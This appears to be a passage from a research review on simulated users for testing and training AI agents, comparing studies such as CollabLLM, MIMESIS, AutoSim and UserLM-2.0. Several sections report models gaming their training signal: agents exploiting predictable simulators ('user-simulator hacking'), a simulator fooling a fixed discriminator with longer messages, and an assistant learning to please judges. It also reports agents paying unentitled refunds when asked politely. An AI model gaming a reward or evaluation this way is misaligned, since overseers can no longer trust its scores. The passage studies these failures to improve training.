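Idle chat from simulated users hurt agents' performance more than anger did. It distracted agents from the task, and the simulated user complained if agents ignored the chat. GPT-4.1 mini performed well with users who were only angry, but its success rate fell to 33.8% with users who were both angry and chatty.

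Training with difficult users helped a smaller model in a separate booking test. When trained only with cooperative users, the model succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of users who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training raised these rates to 93.5% and 85.7%. The same simulator supplied the users for training and testing, so the gain may be smaller with real customers.

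Other benchmarks suggest that anger affects agents' success less than unclear or changing information does. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), an agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient and clear customers. Making them angry lowered this to 55.0%, making them impatient to 48.1% and making them vague to 45.0%. All three changes together lowered it to 40.0%. The test used only 20 tasks, chosen because the customer's manner was likely to matter. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, the agents completed a slightly larger share of calls with angry callers (30.4%) than with calm ones (27.8%).

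*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers 14 kinds of behaviour. Agents resolved 66% of support tickets from plainly cooperative customers, but less than half that share when customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message. Agents had often paid out money or disabled an account key before the correction arrived. Each ticket was paired with only one behaviour, so harder tickets may explain some of the difference. When customers who were not entitled to a refund or credit politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps, about nine in ten agents paid.

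These tests can reveal an agent's weaknesses, but forecasting its success also requires knowing how common each kind of customer is. By ECom-Bench's figures, an agent would succeed about 56% of the time in a shop where 10% of customers are angry, impatient and vague and the rest are calm, patient and clear, and about 49% of the time if half were difficult. Even the right mix would not correct for simulated customers being unable to leave. In Shim and colleagues' test, an agent can infuriate a customer, still receive the remaining details and pass, whereas a real customer might have gone to another shop.

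## Assistants trained on simulated users and then tried on people

Shim and colleagues' booking assistant improved after practising with simulated difficult users, but it was tested on the same simulator it had trained with. To find out whether such practice helps real users, researchers have to test the trained assistant with people. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did this after training with a prompted simulator, and people rated the trained assistant more highly. Suh and colleagues found no gain from training with a prompted simulator, but found one when the simulator was fine-tuned on real users' messages.

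### The user as a training environment

When an assistant trains with a simulated user, each simulated reaction determines both what the assistant must respond to next and how its last reply is scored. The assistant can therefore adapt to habits of the simulated user that real users don't share.

Suppose an assistant can either write a draft immediately, scoring 7 points out of 10, or ask five questions first and score 9 if the user answers them. Training with a simulated user who always answers will teach the assistant to ask. But if 40% of real users leave when they see the questions, asking scores only $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$ points on average, less than writing the draft immediately. The booking systems of 2005 that asked for six details at once had learned a similar habit.

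Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing models make this worse because they react so predictably. Real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls the resulting problem "user-simulator hacking". It trained one agent with a simulator at temperature 0.1, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely words, and another with a simulator at temperature 1.0. The first agent earned higher rewards, and sooner. *LOGIGEN* treats this as a sign of over-optimization, but higher rewards alone don't prove that, since a predictable user is also easier to serve. Testing agents with a different simulated user is a better check, and *LOGIGEN* also tested its agents on τ²-Bench with a model that had not played the user in training. It concludes that more varied simulated users reduce the problem.

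Fine-tuning a simulator on real conversations doesn't remove the problem entirely. As training changes the assistant, its conversations become less like those the simulator learned from, and the simulator's reactions become less reliable. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and running it for only a turn or two. That would limit the errors, but the assistant would have less chance to learn strategies that help later in the conversation, such as asking a good question.

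### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

Assistant training usually rewards one reply at a time. This gives the assistant little reason to ask questions, because a question solves nothing by itself. CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, instead rewards a reply for what happens after it:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o mini plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. This step runs three times for each reply.
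3. A scoring function rates each of the three continuations, and their average is the reply's reward.
4. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is

$$R = S + I - \min(\lambda T,\,1).$$

Here $S$ measures success at the task, such as whether a program passes its tests or how closely a document matches a target article. $I$ is a model judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1. $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user reads and writes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. For coding, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens loses one point, the same amount that a correct program adds.

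In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not ask for. The trained assistant asks what the user wants before writing any code. A judge that sees only these two replies prefers the finished function because it looks more complete, but CollabLLM's reward is higher for the question because the simulated user's answer leads to a correct program.

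Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with GPT-4o mini again playing the user. One version solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when it was told to ask clarifying questions. On document tasks, its interactivity rating rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, though training had rewarded high ratings of this kind.

Training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. In a separate test on questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

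### CollabLLM with 201 people

In the human study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The 17.6% increase in satisfaction that Wu and colleagues report is the difference between these shares in percentage points. Their percentages fit groups of about 60 people, which would give the difference a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 35 points. The result for engagement is somewhat firmer, with 63.8% rating CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original model. People also finished 10.4% faster with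 CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% faster than with the model instructed to ask questions. One participant complained that the instructed model kept asking the same things, so training seems to have taught CollabLLM more than to ask questions more often.

This is good evidence that the whole method can help people, but not that the simulator was good, because no participant used an assistant trained with the same reward and a different simulator.

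### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the simulator's effect. They began each time with the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, and kept the judges and scoring rules the same. Only the simulated user changed. All four simulators were versions of Qwen2.5 14B:

- **Plain role-play:** a prompted model writes all the user's messages from a short statement of intent.
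- **Role-play with real openings:** the first message comes from a real WildChat conversation, and the prompted model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** this adds a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing, to the previous version.
- **Fine-tuned:** the first message is again real, and a model trained on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations writes the rest.

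Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. The researchers then recruited 283 people for the same three kinds of writing task that Wu and colleagues had used. Each participant worked with two assistants at once for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message, the participant chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from there. In these win rates, a tie counts as half a win:

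| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary. They more often called the other trained assistant's writing stiff and heavy on bullet points.

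The confidence intervals account for chance variation in who took part, but not in training. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant once, and a second run might have produced a somewhat better or worse one. They repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the four simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench, but they did not test that assistant with people.

### Results on real chat requests

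WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant writes only the final reply, and three language models decide by majority vote which checklist items the reply satisfies. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply satisfies more items than the other assistant's.

| What the assistant trained with | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
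|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. The human study included only those two simulators, so some of the advantage that people noticed may come from the real openings rather than the fine-tuning. A developer can add real openings to any prompted simulator.

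The last row makes it unclear whether the simulator was needed. That assistant trained by writing single replies to real conversations, each scored separately, and did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours this method because it also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. But nobody compared these two assistants in a test with real people, so the evidence that a fine-tuned simulator is better than an archive of real chats is weaker than the evidence that it is better than role-play.

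The gains also depended on the task. Training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of plain role-play raised the share of items satisfied by 12.9 percentage points for creative writing and 10.2 for editing. The difference was not statistically significant for maths and coding. The human study covered only writing, so the 58.1% win rate probably overstates the benefit for an assistant that people use mostly for code.

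Larger simulators helped only after fine-tuning. With personas, the assistant trained using Qwen2.5 14B as the simulator satisfied 57.7% of items. Replacing that simulator with the stronger Qwen3 14B or Qwen3 32B gave 57.5% and 59.2%, and neither assistant clearly beat the original one. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Most of that improvement came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the assistant trained with the largest simulator beat the untrained assistant 75.0% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model is more fluent but no more like a typical user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the real messages.

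### Trying an assistant with unfamiliar simulators

A developer who can't afford a human study can at least test an assistant with simulators that it did not meet in training. Suh and colleagues did this for every pairing. They also built a second fine-tuned simulator for testing only, using WildChat conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT. These are some of the average scores, out of 100, from the two judges used in training:

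| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. The assistant trained with the plain role-play user scores almost as high as the best assistant when tested with that same user (88.5 against 88.7), but falls nearly 10 points behind when tested with the second fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed this weakness.

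Even so, the assistant trained with plain role-play scored 11.9 points higher than the untrained one when tested with the second fine-tuned simulator, which was not used in its training, but people saw no difference between the two assistants. This may be partly because training had taught the assistant to produce what the judges score highly. Another possible reason is that the simulated conversations covered many subjects, while the people only wrote documents.

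### Why one prompted simulator helped and the other didn't

The instructions to the simulated user can't explain the different results, because Suh and colleagues took theirs from CollabLLM with only small changes. Several other parts of the experiments differed:

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Simulator | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 14B |
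| What the simulated user knows (writing tasks) | The finished document it wants | A short summary of the goal |
| Reward | Task success, interactivity and brevity | Helpfulness |
| Human judgement | Ratings of one assistant over at least eight turns | A choice between two replies at each of at least five turns |

Wu and colleagues directly rewarded engagement and short conversations, which is the most likely reason their participants reported more engagement and finished sooner. An assistant might learn to be engaging and brief even from an unrealistic simulated user. Their ablation suggests that simulating the next turns also helped, since assistants trained with the same three ingredients but no simulated future did worse. But the ablation used only simulated users.

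The information given to the simulated user probably mattered too. A simulated user with a finished article to consult can answer questions about tone or length in ways that bring the draft closer to that article. If it has only a sentence about the goal, it has to make up an answer, so the assistant gains less by asking.

The human studies may also have favoured different behaviour. When people compare two replies side by side, they can easily prefer a complete draft to a good question, even if the question would have led to a better document. Someone who rates a single assistant after eight turns has seen the results of its questions. Model size is a weaker explanation, though an 8-billion-parameter assistant may well ask better questions than one with 3 billion.

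The two results also conflict less than they seem. The confidence interval for plain role-play in Suh and colleagues' study extends to 54.9%, so a small benefit is possible, and the interval for CollabLLM's document ratings extends down to about zero. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to train assistants with CollabLLM's reward and several different simulators, then test them all with people.

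Making simulated users less helpful does not necessarily make them better for training agents. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the simulated user answered in full, but only part of each answer reached the agent. Agents trained on these partial answers handled them no better than agents trained with ideal users. Asking again recovered little of the missing information, so the agents had no useful strategy to learn. Shim and colleagues' difficult users, by contrast, always conveyed the whole task eventually, so an agent could learn to cope with them.

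### A simulator built for training agents

In *MIMESIS*, a project led by Meta researchers, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator specifically to train agents. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict people's messages in 21.2 million examples. They then taught it to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 24 simulation tasks. One task rewarded 13 awkward habits found in the conversations, such as adding requirements after the assistant has made progress or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

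Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and trained a Qwen3 8B agent with it. A second agent was trained the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user. A third trained with MIMESIS and also received coaching. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages and wrote notes on how the agent's replies could have been better. Training then reinforced the parts of each reply that the agent would have been more likely to write if it had been given the note. The agent isn't given these notes or thoughts when it is in use.

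The researchers tested the agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulators that had played no part in their training:

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19.4 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.1 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5 | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
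| Ditto-8B (trained simulator) | 19.5 | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Average of all nine | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

Agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher than those trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, but training with GPT-5.5 had already produced most of the improvement over the untrained agent. The advantage also varied by environment. Averaged over the nine simulators, the FunctionGym score was 20.5 with MIMESIS training and 6.3 with GPT-5.5 training. In τ-bench, the scores were much closer, at 15.6 with MIMESIS, 14.1 with GPT-5.5 and 14.3 with coaching. For a company that wants a better customer-service agent, the τ-bench result is more relevant than the overall average.

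With Claude Opus 5 as the simulated user, every agent also scored zero in one environment. The model refused to play a user whom the agent was supposed to persuade, and the test counted the refusals as failures by the agent.

Phan and colleagues present MIMESIS as a realistic stand-in for people, partly because its calibration error on τ-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 as a simulator. That comparison may not be entirely fair, because they name GPT-5.5 as the agent but use a human success rate of 63.6% that Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 was the agent in the simulated conversations, some of the extra success with other simulators may come from a better agent rather than easier users.

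MIMESIS can also simulate customers who are more awkward than real ones. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The customer simulated by MIMESIS kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. An agent trained with many such customers may learn to expect refusals that real customers seldom make.

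No people tried the agents trained with MIMESIS, so nobody knows whether people would notice their 3.4-point average advantage over agents trained with GPT-5.5. Agreement among nine simulators is weaker evidence than it appears, because Mehri and colleagues found that simulators tend to share flaws. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a much larger gain with an unfamiliar simulator disappeared when people judged the agents, although that experiment used a different scale and different tasks.

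*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) repeats the design of Suh and colleagues' experiment with other simulators and scores the trained assistants on WildBench. That benchmark starts from real requests, but the assistant trained with plain role-play had narrowly beaten the untrained one on it, and tests with people did not confirm the win. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10 and had at least 90 people for each pair of assistants, so a similar test of the assistants trained with MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 would cost about $900 in participant payments.

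## Experiments in making simulators more faithful

Suh and colleagues got a better assistant by changing only the simulated user, which is a practical reason to make simulators more faithful. Researchers have tried methods ranging from adding a few lines to the prompt to further training the model. Most of these methods make simulated users sound more like people, but several also make them worse at conveying their assigned goals.

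### Rewriting the prompt

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings about τ-bench participants to write a new prompt for GPT-5 mini. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after mistakes. They then compared the new prompt with the original on 50 tasks:

| Measure | People | Original prompt | New prompt |
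|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

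The new prompt made the simulator less polite and less inclined to say everything at the start, and both changes brought it closer to people. But the simulator had already expressed doubt and emotion about as often as people did when it used the original prompt. Asking for more of both made it express doubt nearly twice as often and, oddly, emotion half as often.

The index may overstate the damage. About 3.9 of the 6.3 points lost came from the part that covers reactions to errors, which compares the rates of rare behaviours. The fall in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowered the score for that behaviour by 30 points. The larger calibration error matters more to a tester, although 50 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that this small experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt.

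In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tried several prompts for simulating a person talking to a search system. They compared the simulated messages with those in iKAT, a public test of conversational search. The iKAT messages average 12.8 words, while the simulated messages averaged 37.5 words with the default prompt.

They also trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The default prompt's messages gave an AUC of 0.88, and the best of the other prompts only lowered it to 0.84. Giving the model real messages as examples produced almost exactly the right length, 12.3 words, but a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.94. An automatic search for a better prompt shortened the messages to 11.0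 words but made 39% of them polite, compared with 21% before and 12% of the real ones. A prompt can therefore correct a habit that someone has measured while leaving others unchanged or making them worse.

### Profiles taken from real conversations

A prompt can describe the habits of one real person instead of users in general. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write profiles of more than 7,000 people from their WildChat conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 commands that describe the person's habits, with quotations from their messages that show how strong each habit is. For example, one command is to request more options when unsatisfied, and one of its quotations is "share 10 more".

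To test the profiles, GPT-4o simulated the user in 600 WildChat conversations, either with only the person's goal or with the goal and the profile. A GPT-4o judge then compared each simulated conversation with the real one and decided whether they matched in five respects:

| What the judge compared | Goal only | Goal and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
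| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge accounts for most of the starting average. With it excluded, the match rate rose more, from 6.9% to 33.3%, but two thirds of the comparisons still did not match.

Some of the improvement may come from the test conversations themselves. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations taken from the conversation being simulated but kept the commands. In 150 of the 600 cases, the person had no other conversation, so all the commands describe the one the simulator was trying to reproduce. Only 70 profiles came entirely from other conversations.

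Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated τ-bench customers, played by six models. On average, the agent's success rate fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. Some of the failures they describe began with the simulator, though they call this a realistic stress test. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel two reservations, and the simulated customer named both when it had no profile. With a terse profile, it asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four.

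In another task, the customer has to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A simulated customer with a hesitant profile immediately agreed to cancel. The prompt gave the person's style the highest priority, which may explain why the style overrode the task instructions. The profiles also describe how people write to ChatGPT, and the same people might take more care when writing to an airline.

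Hand-written moods cause a different problem, because models vary so much in how they act them out. Told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. When Zhu and colleagues removed such descriptions from τ-bench's retail instructions, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, so some of the benchmark's difficulty had come from how the simulated users acted out their moods.

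### Changing the model's activations

He and colleagues had kept simulated users impatient or sceptical by adjusting the model's activations. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* applies the same idea to the role of user in general. The researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 chatbot conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting the assistant's activations from the user's leaves mainly the difference in role. If $v$ is the average difference, the researchers replace each activation $h$ in one layer of the model with

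$$h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the adjustment is 30% as large as the activation itself.

The adjustment worked well on single requests. When the model had no instruction to act as a user, the adjustment raised the score for how closely its requests resembled a user's from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. In a request for help with flat-pack furniture, for instance, the adjusted model wrote two short sentences instead of one long, thorough one.

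The gain was much smaller when the model played a maths student through a whole conversation. Similarity to real students' writing rose from 2.10 to 2.33 out of 5, while similarity in how they worked with the tutor stayed at 3.13. Counts of particular behaviours help to explain this:

| Share of messages that show | Real students | No adjustment | $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
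| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The adjustment brought misunderstandings close to the human rate. But it made doubt and mistakes far too common and barely reduced the excess of questions.

The researchers tested how well the model predicted when users would leave, using 735 real conversations of eight turns each. After each turn, the model predicted whether the user would stop there. It predicted an early exit in 48% of the conversations without the adjustment and in 67% with it. The researchers describe the increase as stronger disengagement, but every real user stayed for all eight turns, so each predicted early exit was an error.

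The adjustment also made individual students harder to tell apart. When the model had a profile of a student's writing style, adding the adjustment lowered its overall similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. A single direction for "user" pushes every simulated person the same way, so it can correct a fault they all share but can't capture the differences between them.

### Starting from a base model

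Assistant habits come from post-training, so researchers can also avoid them by using a model that never had any. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that a base model is already a simulator of many different people. Let $z$ stand for a writer's personality, mood and goals, none of which are labelled in the training text. The probability that a message $u$ follows a conversation $c$ is then

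$$P(u\mid c)=\int P(u\mid c,z)\,P(z\mid c)\,dz.$$

To simulate a user with a base model, a researcher gives the model the transcript so far and has it write the user's next message. The continuation reflects the range of people who are likely to have written the user's earlier messages, but post-training narrows that range to one helpful voice.

The researchers compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. In one travel-planning conversation, the simulated traveller had about ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other person opened by asking how the traveller was doing. The real traveller and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model also said it was fine, but then asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

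Real travellers expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the post-trained models tended to repeat their instructions word for word, which made their preferences easier to count.

But base models are hard to control. They sometimes drift into a different kind of text, and in a long conversation they can lose track of what their speaker wanted. The researchers therefore propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant model picks one without editing it. They compared the order in which simulated and real users of a booking service took steps such as making requests and giving details. Over three turns, the tandem's divergence from real users was 0.28, compared with 0.33 for one of the larger base models and 0.35 for its post-trained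 version. Each test covered only the next message in an existing conversation, so it remains unclear whether a tandem can pursue a goal from beginning to end.

### Fine-tuning and its effect on test scores

After prompting failed, Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on real iKAT messages. They then ran four more rounds in which the model generated several versions of each message and was trained on those that a classifier scored as most human. The AUC was 0.45 after the first step and stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 in the later rounds, so most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The model still used a narrower vocabulary than real users.

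Three people also tried to pick out the simulated user in 30 pairs of conversations. Each was right 28 to 30 times with the default simulator but 4 to 11 times with the fine-tuned one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and the chance of getting four or fewer right that way is about 3 in 100,000, so at least one of the three evidently noticed a difference and mistook the simulated user for the real one.

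*AutoSim* also measured how realism affects a test's result, which most work on simulators leaves out. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a keyword search on each message and scored the results from 0 to 1, with a higher score when relevant passages appeared near the top. On 116 turns from the 2024 edition of iKAT, the real messages averaged only 0.016. The simulated messages did better:

| Source of the message | Average words | Score above the real messages |
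|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 28 | +0.136 |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 9 | +0.087 |
| Default messages cut short | 11 | +0.071 |
| Fine-tuned model | 12 | +0.014 |

Only the last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Making messages shorter removed less than half of the error, because the simulated messages still contained search terms that the real ones left out. On 86% of the turns, searching with the real message returned nothing relevant. On those turns, searching with the default simulator's message returned something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned model's message. A developer who required a score of 0.05 would have approved this search system after testing it with the default simulator, even though it failed with the real messages.

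The size of the error depends on the search system. People's short messages rely on what they said earlier, which a plain keyword search ignores. In the 2023 data, adding that context to the real messages raised the keyword search's score from 0.088 to 0.225, so a system that keeps track of the conversation might show a smaller error. On 41 turns from that year, no simulator had a detectable bias. The choice of simulator made no difference to how Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked search systems, because the ranking came from a separate model that judged the results. iKAT's organisers wrote the "real" messages, so they are not records of people searching for something they needed.

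Fine-tuning can also teach a simulator to write what its simulated user thinks of the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a study led by Google researchers, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate 238,636 turns from WildChat with the user's possible thoughts, a rating of the assistant's reply from 1 to 5, and whether the user was about to criticise it. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 base models to write such an assessment before each message. These assessments are based on one model's guesses, whereas MIMESIS learned to write similar private thoughts partly from people's own explanations.

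The 12-billion-parameter simulator's text became more like real users' text, and its score rose from 0.77 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The 4-billion-parameter model improved slightly, and the 27-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. At all three sizes, the simulators became a little worse at criticising the assistant when real users did, mainly because they criticised too rarely. When the researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter model to write only the rating, it timed its criticism best but had the least realistic text of the versions they tried.

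The ratings did improve. On the conversations Dou and colleagues had collected, the 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with people's, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size. The researchers then used the ratings of a 4-billion-parameter simulator as the reward for training an assistant, with no separate judge. That assistant satisfied 41.4% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 40.6% for an assistant trained with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator and a judge. The difference is too small to mean much. The clearer benefit is that training without the judge took less than half the computation.

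### Rewarding a simulator for passing as a person

Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the exact words that a person wrote, although the same person could have written many other things. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* instead rewards any message that could pass for that person's. A large judge model sees the person's earlier conversations, the current conversation, and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

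$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell the messages apart, earns 0.5, and every score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because simulators in early trials had learned to write messages that the judge rated more human than the real ones.

After training an 8-billion-parameter model this way, the researchers asked 360 people to choose the real message from each pair. They compared the method, Turing-RL, with fine-tuning alone and with a reward for saying roughly what the real person said. These are the shares of choices in which people picked the simulated message:

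| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

The researchers treat Turing-RL's score of 57% as the best result for chat, but judges would take a perfect simulator for the human only 50% of the time. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* makes the same objection to an earlier experiment in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who choose the machine that often can tell the two apart but are mistaken about which is human. By this standard, fine-tuning alone had already reached the target in chat, and Turing-RL went slightly past it despite the cap. On Reddit, Turing-RL clearly improved on fine-tuning.

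People may not be the strictest judges, however. In most conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real message at least as often as people did, and Turing-RL was also the hardest for it to detect. None of the tests checked whether the simulated users achieved a goal.

A judge that looks at one pair of messages at a time also can't detect a lack of variety. A simulator can most safely fool it by writing the most human-looking message every time, whereas real people often write messages that look less human. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* therefore recommends training a classifier on whole sets of real and simulated messages, which would make repetition easy to detect, and updating it as the simulator changes.

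### UserLM-2.0

UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues released in October 2026, uses a classifier of this kind. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the user's side of WildChat conversations, much as Naous and colleagues had done for UserLM-8B, but left out conversations with only one user message. Then they used reinforcement learning. The simulator held conversations of up to five user messages with an assistant, and each conversation earned

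$$R = R_{\text{quality}}\times\left(R_{\text{coverage}}+R_{\text{naturalness}}+R_{\text{termination}}\right).$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions word for word, repeats one of its own messages or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's requirements that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator classifies the messages as probably from a real user, and 0 if not. Termination is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying all the requirements, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

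Suppose a simulated user conveys four of five requirements, fools the discriminator and leaves too soon. Its reward is $1\times(0.8+1-0.2)=1.6$. One that conveys all five and leaves at the right time but doesn't fool the discriminator gets only $1\times(1+0+0.2)=1.2$. Either would get zero if it copied out its instructions.

The coverage score uses a fuller description of the goal than the simulator receives. Naous and colleagues found that a simulator given every detail just repeats those details, and here it could earn full coverage by paraphrasing them. For example, the simulator might see only "plan a cheap weekend away with children", while the fuller description includes a spending limit and rainy-day activities. It has to think of such details itself, as a person with that goal might. However, it may learn to guess the details that people mention most often, which would make unusual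 requests rarer in simulated conversations than in real ones.

The discriminator is a small model with 395 million parameters. In early experiments, Gul and colleagues trained it once and left it unchanged. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was earning the full naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, which the discriminator accepted. They now retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of the examples for each retraining come from the latest 25 steps, so that it learns to detect the simulator's current ways of fooling it, and half come from earlier steps, which should keep old ways from working again.

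Gul and colleagues compared simulators by counting how many conversations were valid. A conversation is valid if it passes the quality check, it conveys at least 80% of the requirements, the simulated user ends it, and at least one of three detectors classifies it as human.

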